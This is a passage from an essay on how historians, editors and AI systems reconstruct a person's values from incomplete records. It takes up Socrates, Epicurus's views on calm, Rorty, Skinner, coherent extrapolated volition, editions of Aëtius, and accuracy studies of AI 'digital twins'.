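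This passes only half of the strict test, because his followers obviously liked the word too. One of them might have adopted it first and the others copied him. Few philosophical works from the fifth century survive, so the word might also have been more common than it now seems. Wolfsdorf makes the same point about *eudaimonia*, saying that more texts would surely contain more examples.

Scholars often complain that the criterion of dissimilarity leaves them with very little. Patheos' *Alan Segal on the Criteria of Authenticity and the Existence of Jesus* (2010) quotes Segal's answer that the criterion was meant to supply only some facts that nobody could dispute, not a biography. Keith describes a wider dispute about whether the criteria are a legitimate historical method at all. An objection on The Bart Ehrman Blog is that scholars invented them for Jesus and don't use them for figures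 such as Seneca or Jefferson.

The facts that survive the dissimilarity test also give a biased picture of a person's values. The test discards whatever Socrates had in common with other Athenians and, in its strict form, whatever he successfully taught his students. Wolfsdorf conjectures that patriotism was one of Socrates' main motives and that he wanted to make his fellow citizens better at governing Athens. Many Athenians loved their city, so the test would discard Socrates' patriotism even if Wolfsdorf is right.

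## How far can a person's values be extended to questions the record never raises?

Even if scholars agreed on what Socrates valued, they would still face many questions that his students never recorded him answering. Cicero faced a similar gap in 44 BCE, when he was adapting a treatise by the Stoic Panaetius for *On Duties*. Panaetius had promised to discuss whether an act is honourable, whether it is useful, and what to do when the two seem to conflict. He wrote three books on the first two questions but never got to the third, though he lived for another thirty years. Some readers thought he had left it out on purpose, because a Stoic should hold that nothing dishonourable is ever really useful. Cicero replied that Panaetius must have meant to write the discussion, since he had promised it, and then wrote one himself.

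### Filling gaps, predicting answers and imagining reflection

Someone in Cicero's position might be trying to work out what Panaetius himself thought about such conflicts. Panaetius may well have had an opinion and discussed it with his pupils. If so, the answer is a fact about the past, and a lost letter could reveal it.

Predicting Panaetius's answer to a question he never considered is harder. Cicero describes a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine and knows that more ships are on the way, though the Rhodians don't. He reports that two heads of the Stoic school disagreed about whether the merchant should tell them before naming his price. Diogenes of Babylon thought the merchant could keep quiet as long as he didn't deceive anyone about the grain, while his pupil Antipater thought he had to tell them. Panaetius studied with Antipater, so a reader might guess that he would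 have agreed with his teacher. But Diogenes and Antipater were both Stoics and still disagreed, so knowing someone's principles may not be enough to predict their answer.

A reader might instead want to know what Panaetius would have thought after reflection or with better information. He might have changed his mind after hearing both arguments at length, or after learning how prices affect the supply of grain in a famine. Even asking the real Panaetius would not have settled this, because the question is about a better-informed version of him that never existed.

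Cicero made it clear that he had written the missing part himself. Many people who extend a dead philosopher's views are less careful, and present their conclusions about what he should have thought as what he did think.

### Historical and rational reconstruction

Historians of philosophy have argued for decades about how far to update the views of the people they study. In *The historiography of philosophy* (1984), the American philosopher Richard Rorty describes two ways of reading dead philosophers. A historical reconstruction explains what a thinker meant in the terms of the thinker's own time. A rational reconstruction treats the thinker as a colleague in a current debate, which usually means supplying facts and concepts the thinker lacked. Critics call this anachronistic, while its defenders think the alternative is to study old mistakes for their own sake. Rorty thought scholars should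 do both kinds of reconstruction but keep them separate.

Historical reconstruction can go beyond what a thinker said. Richard Rorty's example is what John Locke would have said to Thomas Hobbes if Hobbes had lived a few decades longer. Rorty saw no reason why historians shouldn't agree on the answer, and thought a newly discovered manuscript in which Locke imagined the conversation might prove them right. *Richard Rorty on the Historiography of Philosophy* (2014), a blog post that quotes Rorty's essay at length, adds that the manuscript would confirm their account of Locke but not of Hobbes.

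Rorty did not expect rational reconstructions to agree. He wrote that followers of Frege, Popper and Heidegger would each re-educate Plato differently before arguing with him. He also thought it reasonable to say that Locke found out what he really meant in his *Second Treatise* only after talking in heaven with Jefferson, Marx and Rawls. Some of the ideas from that conversation would be Rawls's, so it is a poor way to find out what Locke valued in 1689, though it may be a good way to find out what is valuable in his book.

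Historical and rational reconstruction are not always easy to keep apart. Hangai (2023), in *What is Rational Reconstruction in the History of Philosophy?*, points out that Rorty recommends doing them separately but also argues that they are inseparable, because readers can understand other people's language only by using their own concepts. Hangai suggests distinguishing a scholar's purpose from the method used. For example, most work on philosophers of Epicurus' period involves reconstructing arguments from scattered remains, but scholars can do this purely to find out what someone believed.

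Hangai also defends some uses of modern concepts. If an interpretation that relies on a modern concept fits the evidence better than its rivals, this may show that the author already had the concept in a rough form. The interpreter then has to point to passages where the author seems to use it. Without them, the interpreter may only have shown what the author could have said with a better vocabulary.

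### Why interpretation needs charity

The Greek philosopher Epicurus wrote that the sun is about as big as it looks. Someone still learning Greek might reasonably wonder whether the word he used meant "sun" at all. The best evidence that it did is that most of what Greek authors said using the word is true of the sun, such as that it rises, sets and gives heat. So the reader has to assume that these authors were mostly right about the sun to discover that Epicurus was wrong about its size.

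What people say depends on both what they mean and what they believe, so an interpreter who knows neither can't work out one without assuming something about the other. Donald Davidson's solution was to assume that speakers are mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, and W. V. Quine and Davidson made it central to the theory of interpretation in the second half of the twentieth century. Values raise a similar problem. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer can't infer people's values from their behaviour without assuming something about how rational those people are.

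Hangai objects to a related claim, that we can't understand a sentence without taking it to be true or false. We plainly can, for example when we read a sentence about an unfamiliar subject. But the objection doesn't remove the need for charity, because it applies to single sentences in a language we already understand, and charity explains how we could have come to understand the language at all.

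A more serious objection is that charitable interpretation makes past thinkers agree with their interpreters. In the *Politics*, Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. Readers who can't believe a great philosopher was so wrong about something so important may look for irony or hidden criticism, and a few modern scholars have argued that he was quietly undermining the slavery of his day. If readers did this with every uncomfortable passage, they would find only their own opinions in the history of ethics.

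The usual reply is that charity should make people understandable, not correct. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed that interpreters should attribute to others the beliefs that the interpreters would probably have had in the same position. By this standard, we should expect a Greek who had lived among slaveholders all his life to make mistakes about slavery. We should also expect some mistakes about astronomy from Epicurus, who trusted the senses and argued that if distance made the sun look smaller, it would have faded the sun's colour even more. Davidson's defenders add that we can recognise a disagreement only if we share other beliefs. For example, we can tell that Aristotle disagreed with us about slavery only because we assume he was talking about the same institution.

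I find this reply persuasive for passages we can read, because the words limit what an interpreter can do with them.

Extending someone's values is riskier, because nothing Aristotle wrote can contradict an interpreter's claim about what Aristotle would have thought of factory work. Charitable reading also encourages interpreters to present a thinker as more consistent than the evidence warrants. Hangai gives the example of Bertrand Russell, who forced logically coherent systems on the philosophers he wrote about.

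### Inferring values from other values

Consistency may nevertheless be a useful assumption, because people value many things as means to other things. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) applies this idea to what he calls the value generalization problem, which is that people care about far more outcomes than they ever get the chance to show. De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had to run from one. A system that learned only from his behaviour would have to infer this preference from what he does in other situations.

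Statistics can help predict what a person would want if there are similar cases. For example, a music service can recommend a band its user has never heard. Statistics are less useful for very personal situations, and no use for unprecedented events. Yet people make such predictions easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because it would threaten health and bodily safety, which the cousin almost certainly values.

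He defines a value as how a person would judge an outcome on encountering it, so people can have values about things they have never thought of. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact on each further outcome x is the difference o makes to it, according to the person's own beliefs:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

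In one example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she doesn't want flu. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and that she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 40 to 10 per cent. Her expected value is then −1 with the vaccine and −4 without it, so getting vaccinated is worth 3 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she believed she was already immune, it would be worth nothing to her. Someone who sees her get vaccinated can also infer that she wants to avoid flu, and so predict that she might welcome other ways of avoiding it.

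De Font-Reaulx argues that ordinary utility functions can record that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. He cites many neuroscience studies as evidence that people's minds calculate expected value in roughly this way, by deriving some values from others.

Those studies support the claim that values have a structure, but they don't show that an observer can recover a particular person's structure from a few remarks. The scorpion example is also unusually easy. Nearly everyone values health, so the prediction would be right for almost anyone, just as someone who always guessed the common answer did better than patients' relatives. A biographer usually wants to know where a person's values were unusual, and that requires evidence of how that person's own values were linked.

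### When an editor supplied the links

Suppose an anthology contains a teacher's advice to own little, followed by the remark that rich people never know who their friends are. A reader would naturally infer that the teacher recommended frugality as a way to find sincere friendship. Suppose sincere friendship is worth 10 and its absence 0, and the teacher thought frugality raised the chance of finding it from 30 to 70 per cent. Frugality is then worth 4. But it would also be worth 4 if the teacher valued it that much for its own sake and thought it had no effect on friendship.

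Both accounts explain why the teacher recommended frugality, and how strongly. They differ on the case of a castaway on a desert island, who has no chance of making friends. Frugality is worth nothing there if the teacher valued it only as a means to friendship, but it is still worth 4 if the teacher valued it for its own sake. The only evidence for choosing between the accounts is that the two remarks are next to each other, and the compiler may have put them together.

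Real editors have both added and removed links of this kind. When Athenaeus introduced Aristotle's story about the dancing horses of Sybaris with a remark about luxury, he gave it a moral that may not have been Aristotle's. A reader who took the remark as Aristotle's might conclude that he would have supported laws against luxury on the grounds that luxury weakens cities. He might have, but the story isn't evidence of it.

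The 1887 edition of Darwin's autobiography is a rare case in which we can check a guess about a person's values that goes beyond the record. Suppose its readers had asked whether Darwin would have been glad to discover that Christianity was true. They might well have guessed that he would, since they knew only that he had found it hard to believe. His family had cut a passage on everlasting punishment that shows he would not have been glad, so the readers would have guessed wrong because they were missing his reason.

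De Font-Reaulx's method is therefore only as reliable as the evidence for the links. A reason is more likely to be the author's if it appears in the same sentence as the value it explains, or if two independent sources report it. Readers can test a proposed structure by setting aside some of an author's surviving work and checking whether the structure predicts what that work contains. If those predictions are wrong, the structure is unlikely to do better on questions the author didn't answer.

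De Font-Reaulx raises but does not solve a problem that remains even when the structure is correct. Someone may value smoking only because they falsely believe it is almost harmless. A learner should keep that belief in the calculation to predict what the person would choose, but replace it with an accurate one to work out what they would want if they were well informed. Both answers are about the smoker's values, and the formula can't determine which one the learner should act on.

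### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts from a similar case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

Yudkowsky then extends the idea to moral growth. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and wants to become someone who doesn't hate. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because Fred would be horrified by it if he became more like the person he wants to be. *normative extrapolated volition*, a later page on the individual version of the theory, gives a milder example. Someone who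 campaigns against green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop after seeing how much of the campaign came from bitterness towards people who wear them.

Coherent extrapolated volition is what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had matured together. It includes only the wishes they would then share. Yudkowsky proposed it as the starting goal for an extremely powerful AI, partly so that its programmers would not have to impose their own moral principles on everyone else.

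He used three informal measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. If Fred might want a banana tomorrow or might not, depending on chance, his volition is spread.
- **Muddle** is how far the person's wishes contradict one another, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got the banana.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person now. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once, but might need years of education to understand other conclusions.

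Yudkowsky thought people should usually extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere. He was willing to let an AI go further, but it was supposed to stop and ask for help when the result became too chaotic. Readers of old records have reasons to be at least as cautious. Yudkowsky's imagined AI might have a complete readout of a person's brain, whereas a historian may have three letters and some maxims, and can't ask their author whether an extrapolation has gone too far.

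### Different routes to different values

A common objection is that people who start with the same values may end up with different ones, depending on how they reflect. Suppose a reflective person finds two arguments equally convincing, one that only experiences matter and the other that understanding the truth matters even when it makes no difference to experience. They accept whichever they read first, then reject the other because it conflicts with a principle they now hold. The person could therefore end up with either view depending only on the reading order, and would be well informed and consistent in both cases.

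More information would not necessarily help, because both versions could know every relevant fact and still disagree about what matters. Requiring them to reflect in the best order doesn't help either, unless there is a way to identify that order without already favouring one of the conclusions.

Yudkowsky expected that different possible futures of Fred, his example person, would probably produce different AIs. He also acknowledged that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable results, though they might also converge. This didn't worry him much as long as the result was a good place to live. That attitude is reasonable for someone choosing a future, who may be content with any of several good ones, but it doesn't help a biographer, who can't attribute two contradictory values to Epicurus just because both are admirable.

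Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, doubts that there is always a correct way to extend moral ideas to new cases. Someone deciding whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments might reach different answers depending on how they refine their existing views. When two people disagree about such a case, it can be hard to tell whether they started with different concepts or developed the same concept differently. Carlsmith still thinks people can reasonably care about extending their values in their own way, even if that way isn't objectively correct.

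A reader extending a dead philosopher's values to new questions can look for conclusions the philosopher would have reached through many reasonable courses of reading and discussion. If Epicurus would have opposed needless torture whatever he read and whomever he talked to, a reader can attribute that conclusion to him with some confidence. If his answer would have depended on the order in which he heard the arguments, the reader can honestly report only a set of possible answers, and needs further support to claim that any one of them reflects what he "really" valued.

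### Would Epicurus approve of a drug for calm?

Epicurus taught that pleasure is the goal of life, and that its highest form is freedom from pain in the body and disturbance in the mind. He thought the worst disturbances came from fear of the gods and of death, and that people could cure them by understanding nature. The gods don't interfere in human life, and death is nothing to us, because when it comes we no longer exist.

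Suppose a doctor could offer him a drug that gives lasting calm. It has no side effects and leaves everyday judgement intact. But people who take it stop fearing death without ever understanding why they have nothing to fear. Two accounts of Epicurus' values fit his surviving works reasonably well:

- **Calm alone.** Epicurus valued calm for its own sake and understanding only as a means to it. Once convinced that the drug worked, he would approve.
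- **Calm with understanding.** Epicurus valued the calm of someone who sees the world as it is. The drug produces something else that merely feels similar, so he would not approve.

The main evidence comes from Epicurus's letters to his followers and from the *Principal Doctrines*, a collection of forty short sayings. Diogenes Laertius preserved both in his *Lives*.

| Source | What Epicurus wrote, in paraphrase | Account it favours |
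|---|---|---|
| *Principal Doctrines*, 10 | If the pleasures of dissolute people removed their fears and taught them the limits of desire, we would have no reason to blame them | Calm alone, though the pleasures would have to teach something |
| *Principal Doctrines*, 11 | If we had never been troubled by the heavens, by death or by ignorance of the limits of pain and desire, we would not need natural science | Calm alone |
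| *Letter to Menoeceus* | Believing myths about the gods would be better than being a slave to the natural philosophers' fate, because the myths leave some hope | Calm alone |
| *Letter to Menoeceus* | It is better to reason well and be unlucky than to reason badly and be lucky | Calm with understanding |
| *Letter to Herodotus* | Peace of mind is release from these fears and a constant memory of the most important principles | Calm with understanding |

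Each account can explain most of the evidence for the other. If Epicurus valued calm alone, he could still have told his students to keep the main principles in mind because he thought this would keep them calm, and preferred good reasoning to luck because it works more often over a lifetime. If he valued understanding as well, his remark about natural science could apply only to people who had never been afraid, not to people whose fears a drug had suppressed. His comparison of myths with fate shows only which of the two mistakes he thought worse.

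The eleventh doctrine is the hardest of these passages to explain on the second account. Someone who valued understanding nature for its own sake would probably not have written that people without these fears have no need of it. In another letter, to Pythocles, Epicurus wrote that knowledge of the heavens has no purpose except peace of mind and firm conviction. The evidence therefore leans towards his valuing such knowledge only for the calm it brings, but "firm conviction" leaves some doubt, since he may have meant a conviction that rests on good reasons.

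An editor is unlikely to have created this impression by rearranging the sayings. Some scholars have suspected that a follower compiled the *Principal Doctrines*, so their order is weak evidence of how Epicurus connected them. But the eleventh doctrine links fear and natural science within a single sentence. The selection of texts could still mislead us. Diogenes Laertius reports that Epicurus' works filled about 300 rolls, and the letters he chose to copy are mostly summaries for students. In these, Epicurus had good reason to stress how useful his philosophy was for achieving calm, whatever else he valued about it.

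The two accounts are hard to tell apart because Epicurus thought calm and understanding always went together. In the twelfth doctrine, he says that people can't get rid of their fears about the most important things without knowing the nature of the universe. If that is true, someone who values only calm and someone who also values understanding will study the same subjects and give their students the same advice, and they will differ only in cases like the drug, where calm comes without understanding.

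The answer therefore depends on the task. If the task is to predict what Epicurus would have said in Athens, the most likely answer is that no such drug could exist. We learn from that what he believed about fear, but very little about what he valued. To find out whether he would have approved, we have to move from prediction to reflection and imagine him giving up the belief that made the question unnecessary.

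The best evidence would be a passage in which Epicurus compared two equally calm people, only one of whom understood why there was nothing to fear. Diogenes Laertius lists two works that might have contained one, *On the Goal* and *On Choices and Avoidances*, but both are lost. The library that Vesuvius buried at Herculaneum in 79 CE included parts of Epicurus' *On Nature* and many works by his later follower Philodemus, so a relevant passage could still turn up there. If Philodemus wrote it, it might show only how the school extended its founder's views two centuries later.

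Anecdotes about how Epicurus lived are less useful. The ancient biographer Hermippus wrote that on the day he died, Epicurus got into a warm bath, drank undiluted wine and told his friends to remember his teachings. If the story is true, he was willing to take something for the pain. But he had already spent his life studying nature, so he wasn't giving up understanding for calm, and both accounts of his values would predict the same behaviour.

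Epicurus may also never have decided between calm and understanding. He believed that calm required understanding, so he had no need to ask which he would keep if he could have only one. In that case, no papyrus could supply his answer. He might have accepted the drug if he began with his remark on natural science, but refused it if he began with his description of peace of mind.

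## What counts as a faithful representation of a person's values?

A one-page summary of Epicurus's values would have to describe him as valuing calm alone or calm with understanding, or include both readings. Whether the summary is faithful depends on what it is meant to do. It could keep his words, state his doctrines correctly, let readers predict his choices, be one he would accept, or show how certain each part is. It could do one of these well and another badly.

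### Five standards

**Keeping the person's words** means reproducing exactly what they said or wrote. Plutarch often did this when he attacked the Stoics for contradicting themselves. Ian Kidd, whose paper is among those reviewed in *Fragment-sammlungen philosophischer Texte der Antike* (1999), thinks Plutarch had read most of the books he cited, but found that he quoted passages out of context and did not allow for authors changing their minds. If a Stoic praised wealth at thirty and dismissed it at sixty, quoting both remarks side by side would keep his words but attribute to him a contradictory doctrine he never held.

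Exact words still matter, because losing one can change a person's apparent reasons. The philosopher Porphyry quoted a line in which the poet Empedocles laments his terrible deeds, and scholars took it to express guilt about eating meat. A papyrus in Strasbourg includes a word meaning "with claws" that is missing from Porphyry's version. Oliver Primavesi now thinks Empedocles felt guilty about killing living beings.

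**Stating the doctrines correctly** means attributing to a person only what they held, in whatever words make it clear. For example, it would be correct to say that Diogenes of Babylon and Antipater, the two Stoics who discussed the grain merchant at Rhodes, both believed that nothing dishonourable is useful. But this shared belief wouldn't predict their choices, since they disagreed about what the merchant should do.

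**Predicting the person's choices** means saying correctly what they would do, including in cases the record doesn't cover. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem shows that correct predictions can come from a wrong account of someone's values. If we say that a frugal philosopher craves luxury but always does the opposite of what would secure it, we will predict every frugal choice correctly. Yet the philosopher would reject this description, and it gets their doctrine backwards.

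**An account the person would accept** is one in which they would recognise themselves. The campaigner against green shoes would happily accept an account that gave kindness as the motive, but anyone who relied on it would be surprised by how the campaigner treated people who wore green shoes.

**Showing how certain each part is** means giving each claim the confidence the evidence supports. About four in five of the claims an author marks as 80 per cent likely should be true. But a portrait can meet this standard and still predict nothing about the person. For example, an author could make a hundred yes-or-no claims, mark each as 50 per cent likely, and be right about half of them.

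Certainty differs from the other standards because it can be added to any of them. An editor can be sure of a sentence's wording but not of the doctrine it expresses, or sure of the doctrine but not of how the author would have applied it. Acceptance is the hardest standard to check because, while a new papyrus can confirm a quotation or a prediction about a lost book, no discovery could show what a dead author would say about a modern description.

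### Skinner's condition

Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought at Cambridge, argued in 1969 that nobody can be said to have meant or done something that they "could never be brought to accept as a correct description" of what they meant or did (quoted in *Richard Rorty on the Historiography of Philosophy*). This condition can only rule descriptions out, because a person might accept several incompatible accounts of a remark they barely remember, and at most one of them would be right.

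Skinner wanted to stop historians from attributing their own concerns to the dead. Asard's *Quentin Skinner and His Critics* describes several of the errors Skinner had in mind. Historians who expect every great author to have a doctrine on every standard topic may build one out of a few scattered remarks. They may also mistake a book's later importance for its author's purpose. For example, it may be fair to call John Locke a founder of liberalism, but not to say that he intended to found it.

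The condition depends heavily on what "brought to accept" allows. Suppose a biographer says that Socrates valued critical thinking. Socrates never used the phrase, but he might agree once someone had explained it. Richard Rorty went much further and said that we are also interested in what an "ideally reasonable and educated Aristotle" could accept. That Aristotle might admit he had mistaken an early stage of biology, sorting things into kinds, for the essence of all science, though the historical Aristotle would probably have refused.

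The more education we allow, the less we learn from acceptance about the person who lived. With enough argument, Aristotle might agree that his own principles condemned slavery, but that wouldn't be evidence that he had valued the freedom of slaves. One reasonable limit would be to explain unfamiliar words and remind him of what he had said and done, without giving him new arguments about what to value. Rorty's version is better suited to working out what Aristotle should have thought.

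### People who misdescribe themselves

A miser may sincerely believe that he is only being prudent. If no one could persuade him otherwise, Skinner's condition would rule out the true description, that he is a miser. Keane makes a similar objection in *More Theses on the Philosophy of History*, arguing that Skinner's approach can allow for authors who deliberately deceive their readers, but not for utterances distorted without the speaker's knowledge, like those of a dreamer.

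Skinner's distinction between intentions and motives partly answers this question. An author's intentions, as Asard explains, include whether a remark was serious or ironic, while the motives are what prompted it. People are usually better judges of whether they were joking than of why they made the joke. So the miser should have considerable authority on whether he was recommending thrift to his nephew, but much less on whether he did it out of love of money.

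Some claims about a person's values concern intentions, such as what they meant to praise, but what they cared about may show mainly in their motives. When a person rejects a claim about their motives, it makes more sense to treat the rejection as evidence than as the final word. If a man described as a miser points out that he paid for his sister's medical treatment, his biographer should reconsider. The biographer learns less if the man is merely offended.

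The dead can't reject an account of their views, so historians need another way to check it. Skinner studied the conventions an author was writing under. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli says that rulers must learn when not to be virtuous. Someone who had read only that book couldn't tell that he was deliberately attacking the advice in other handbooks for princes, because he doesn't say so in it. Comparing it with those handbooks shows what his first readers would have understood him to be doing.

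Judging whether a representation is faithful is harder with Socrates, because the books most similar to the accounts of him are also by his students. A scholar who imagines asking for his approval has to base the imagined Socrates on someone's account. Plato's Socrates would object to the claim that he could teach people what virtue is, while Xenophon's might accept it. The result therefore depends mostly on which student the scholar already trusted.

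### How editors show uncertainty

Editors of ancient texts can't ask the author either, so they show readers how much of a text is secure. When manuscripts differ, the editor prints one reading and lists the others in notes at the foot of the page, called the critical apparatus. The editor also records there who proposed each conjecture, or guessed reading. Angle brackets usually mark words that an editor has added.

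Editors also separate quotation from report. Diels's collection of the early Greek philosophers puts reports about each thinker in a section labelled A, quotations in B and imitations in C. Quotations and reports are often hard to tell apart, because ancient authors frequently restated their predecessors' thoughts in their own technical terms. John Dillon, another contributor to the volume reviewed in *Fragment-sammlungen philosophischer Texte der Antike*, warns that such labels can make a passage look "more secure than it is", particularly to inexperienced readers. Dillon also studied how the philosopher Proclus introduced other people's views with the Greek word for "for", and concluded that Proclus's use of the word depended on how far he agreed with the view, not on how closely he followed its wording.

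Naming the source of each passage is simple but very useful, especially when the source is a dialogue. *Aëtiana V*, the 2020 edition of Aëtius, singles out the label "Cicero ND 1.118 (the Academic Cotta speaks)". The label shows that the words come from Cicero's *On the Nature of the Gods* and that he gave them to a character from a sceptical school, so readers won't automatically take Cotta's opinion for Cicero's.

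These conventions can mislead readers if the editor is careless. Bottler's study of pseudo-Plutarch and Stobaeus prints the two authors in separate columns and marks where they differ. *Pseudo-Plutarch und Stobaios* (2016), a review of the study, checks her treatment of two sentences about Pythagoras. Pseudo-Plutarch describes one of Pythagoras' principles as the "material" cause, but the two manuscripts of Stobaeus have a word meaning "its own" instead. Bottler prints "material" for Stobaeus too and never mentions the manuscripts' word, so someone comparing the columns would think the two authors agreed. For another word in the same passage, she gives the manuscripts' reading but lists "eternal" beside it without saying that an eighteenth-century editor conjectured it.

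An edition can record every variant correctly and still hide uncertainty about what the words mean. The Teubner and Oxford series of classical texts don't include translations. Battezzato (2025), in *The End of Philology*, thinks this omission implies that each text has a single, obvious translation, even though translating a passage often makes scholars doubt the transmitted text. He also argues that no edition of an ancient text is definitive, and that philologists have damaged their discipline by claiming certainty the evidence didn't support. His examples include the manuscripts of Pindar's poems, for which two incompatible family trees are both possible.

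### Diels's two columns and the single text of 2020

Aëtius's work survives only through other authors, and its two main editions treat it differently. Diels's 1879 edition prints pseudo-Plutarch on the left and Stobaeus on the right, with further witnesses at the foot of the page or after the text. A reader can see which of them preserved a given opinion and where their wording differs. If one attributes a belief to Aristotle and the other says that Aristotle was describing the Pythagoreans, the reader sees both versions.

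Diels thought that pseudo-Plutarch had kept Aëtius' order better, so he often moved entries in the Stobaeus column to match. The layout is therefore less neutral than it looks. The Stobaeus column is not an accurate copy of Stobaeus, and the two columns together do not reconstruct Aëtius. They also make it harder to read a chapter as Aëtius seems to have planned it, as a series of contrasting answers to one question. In a review of Mansfeld and Runia's preparatory work, Komorowska (2009) called for a new edition that took account of what Diels had neglected or suppressed, though she thought his reasons understandable.

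Mansfeld and Runia's 2020 edition prints one continuous text, so readers can follow the disagreement in each chapter from one opinion to the next. It also uses evidence that Diels didn't have. Mansfeld and Runia explain in the commentary how they reconstructed each chapter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about six-sevenths of the original work survives.

An editor who prints a single text has to choose between the witnesses even where, as Bottler argues, nobody can recover what their common source said. In the new edition, the readings of pseudo-Plutarch and Stobaeus appear only in the apparatus, so a reader of the main text alone won't notice where one witness takes over from the other. Mansfeld and Runia called their 2009 trial version of one book a reading text and did not intend it to represent Aëtius' actual words, but a page of continuous Greek under an author's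 name looks as if it does. Even the name on both editions is Diels's hypothesis, which rests, as Lebedev points out, on only three mentions in Theodoret.

Readers are more likely to forget these doubts when the text circulates without the evidence. A later edition in the Loeb Classical Library has essentially the same text and, according to Complete Review, "far less supporting material". It is much easier to use, and most readers don't need hundreds of pages of commentary on each book. But a reader who copies a sentence from it may pass on a careful conjecture as something Aëtius wrote. The same could happen to a summary of someone's values if people kept the conclusions and dropped the notes.

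### A sample entry for Socrates

An entry on one of Socrates' values could use the same conventions. The percentages below are rough judgements of the evidence, and another reader could reasonably put some of them ten or twenty points higher or lower.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Value ascribed | Socrates thought it good to need little |
| Quotation | None that is secure. "Needing nothing is divine" comes from Xenophon, *Memorabilia*, book 1 (Socrates speaks, answering Antiphon), and Xenophon may have invented the conversation |
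| Reports by critics | A comic fragment, probably of 423 BCE: Socrates has no decent cloak but never stoops to sponging a meal. Eupolis: he is a beggar |
| Reports by admirers | Xenophon: everything he owns would sell for five minae. Plato: he could afford a fine of one mina |
| Dependence | The comedians can't have used Plato or Xenophon. Xenophon may have used Plato, so their agreement may count for less than two independent reports |
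| Reading A | He valued needing little for its own sake, as something close to divine: 35% |
| Reading B | He valued it as a means, because it left him free to practise philosophy without charging fees: 35% |
| Reading C | He was simply poor, and his admirers supplied the principle: 30% |
| Confidence in related claims | He was poor: 95%. He thought needing little was good, for either reason: 70%. Xenophon's sentence preserves his wording: under 10% |

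The entry gives a separate figure for Socrates' poverty because the evidence for it is much better than the evidence for his attitude to it. A single figure might lead readers to think that the comedians' jokes about his cloak strongly supported the philosophy in Xenophon. The remark about sponging is the entry's only report by a critic that bears on his attitude, and it fits either of the first two readings. The entry also shows that another joke about his clothes would change very little, while an early report that he had turned down a comfortable living would count against Reading C.

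### One portrait or several

The entry is fairly easy to write because the witnesses mostly agree about how Socrates lived. They disagree about what he claimed to know and how he talked to people. In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates says he is ignorant about ethics and mostly refutes others, while Xenophon's Socrates never admits ignorance and mostly gives advice. An author could combine the two accounts into one Socrates or present them separately.

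The case for a single portrait of Socrates is that all the portraits describe the same man. A reader who wants to know what he would have thought about something needs an answer, and unranked portraits leave the reader to choose between them. Presenting them side by side can also make a poor witness look as reliable as a better one. Some of the portraits may not even conflict, since Socrates might have refuted confident intellectuals and advised practical men.

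Combining accounts of a person can produce a portrait that matches none of them. Plato's Socrates claims ignorance and mostly refutes people, while Xenophon's claims knowledge and mostly gives advice. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Plato was right on both points and a 40 per cent chance that Xenophon was. If the reader records only the probabilities for each point, anyone who uses them may treat the points as independent. That person would then see a 48 per cent chance that Socrates either claimed ignorance and mostly gave advice, or claimed knowledge and mostly refuted people. The original reader gave those combinations no chance. Choosing the likelier answer on each point doesn't help, because it reproduces Plato's portrait and drops Xenophon's.

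Skinner calls a related mistake the "mythology of coherence". Historians who assume that an author must have had a consistent system may keep rereading until they find one, and so write a history of "thoughts which no one ever actually succeeded in thinking". The idea that Socrates adapted to his companions is a reasonable hypothesis, but anyone who believes it should present it as a third portrait with its own evidence, so that readers don't mistake it for something Plato or Xenophon reported.

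Keeping the portraits separate is therefore more faithful when each witness's account is internally consistent but conflicts with another's, provided that the author says how likely each portrait is. Where independent witnesses agree, separate portraits only add length. For example, Plato and Xenophon agree on whether Socrates would have charged for his conversation, so a reader needs only one answer, but they differ on whether he would have offered to teach virtue, so the reader needs both answers and the name of the student who gave each.

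## How well do AI systems reconstruct a person's values from records?

Nobody can ask Socrates whether an account of his values is right, so the best evidence comes from tests on living people. Researchers give a system part of what someone has said or written, have it predict the person's answers to new questions, and compare the predictions with the real answers. They call a model built to make these predictions a digital twin. Most digital twins run on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can read a long record before answering.

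### Accurate on average

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues modelled 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models given both interviews and survey answers predicted participants' answers to an American social survey 86 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Models given only demographic facts reached 74 per cent.

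Comparing a twin with people's own consistency is reasonable, since nobody could predict answers that change from one week to the next, but it raises the scores. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins built from Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. These twins scored 88 per cent with this adjustment and 72 per cent without it.

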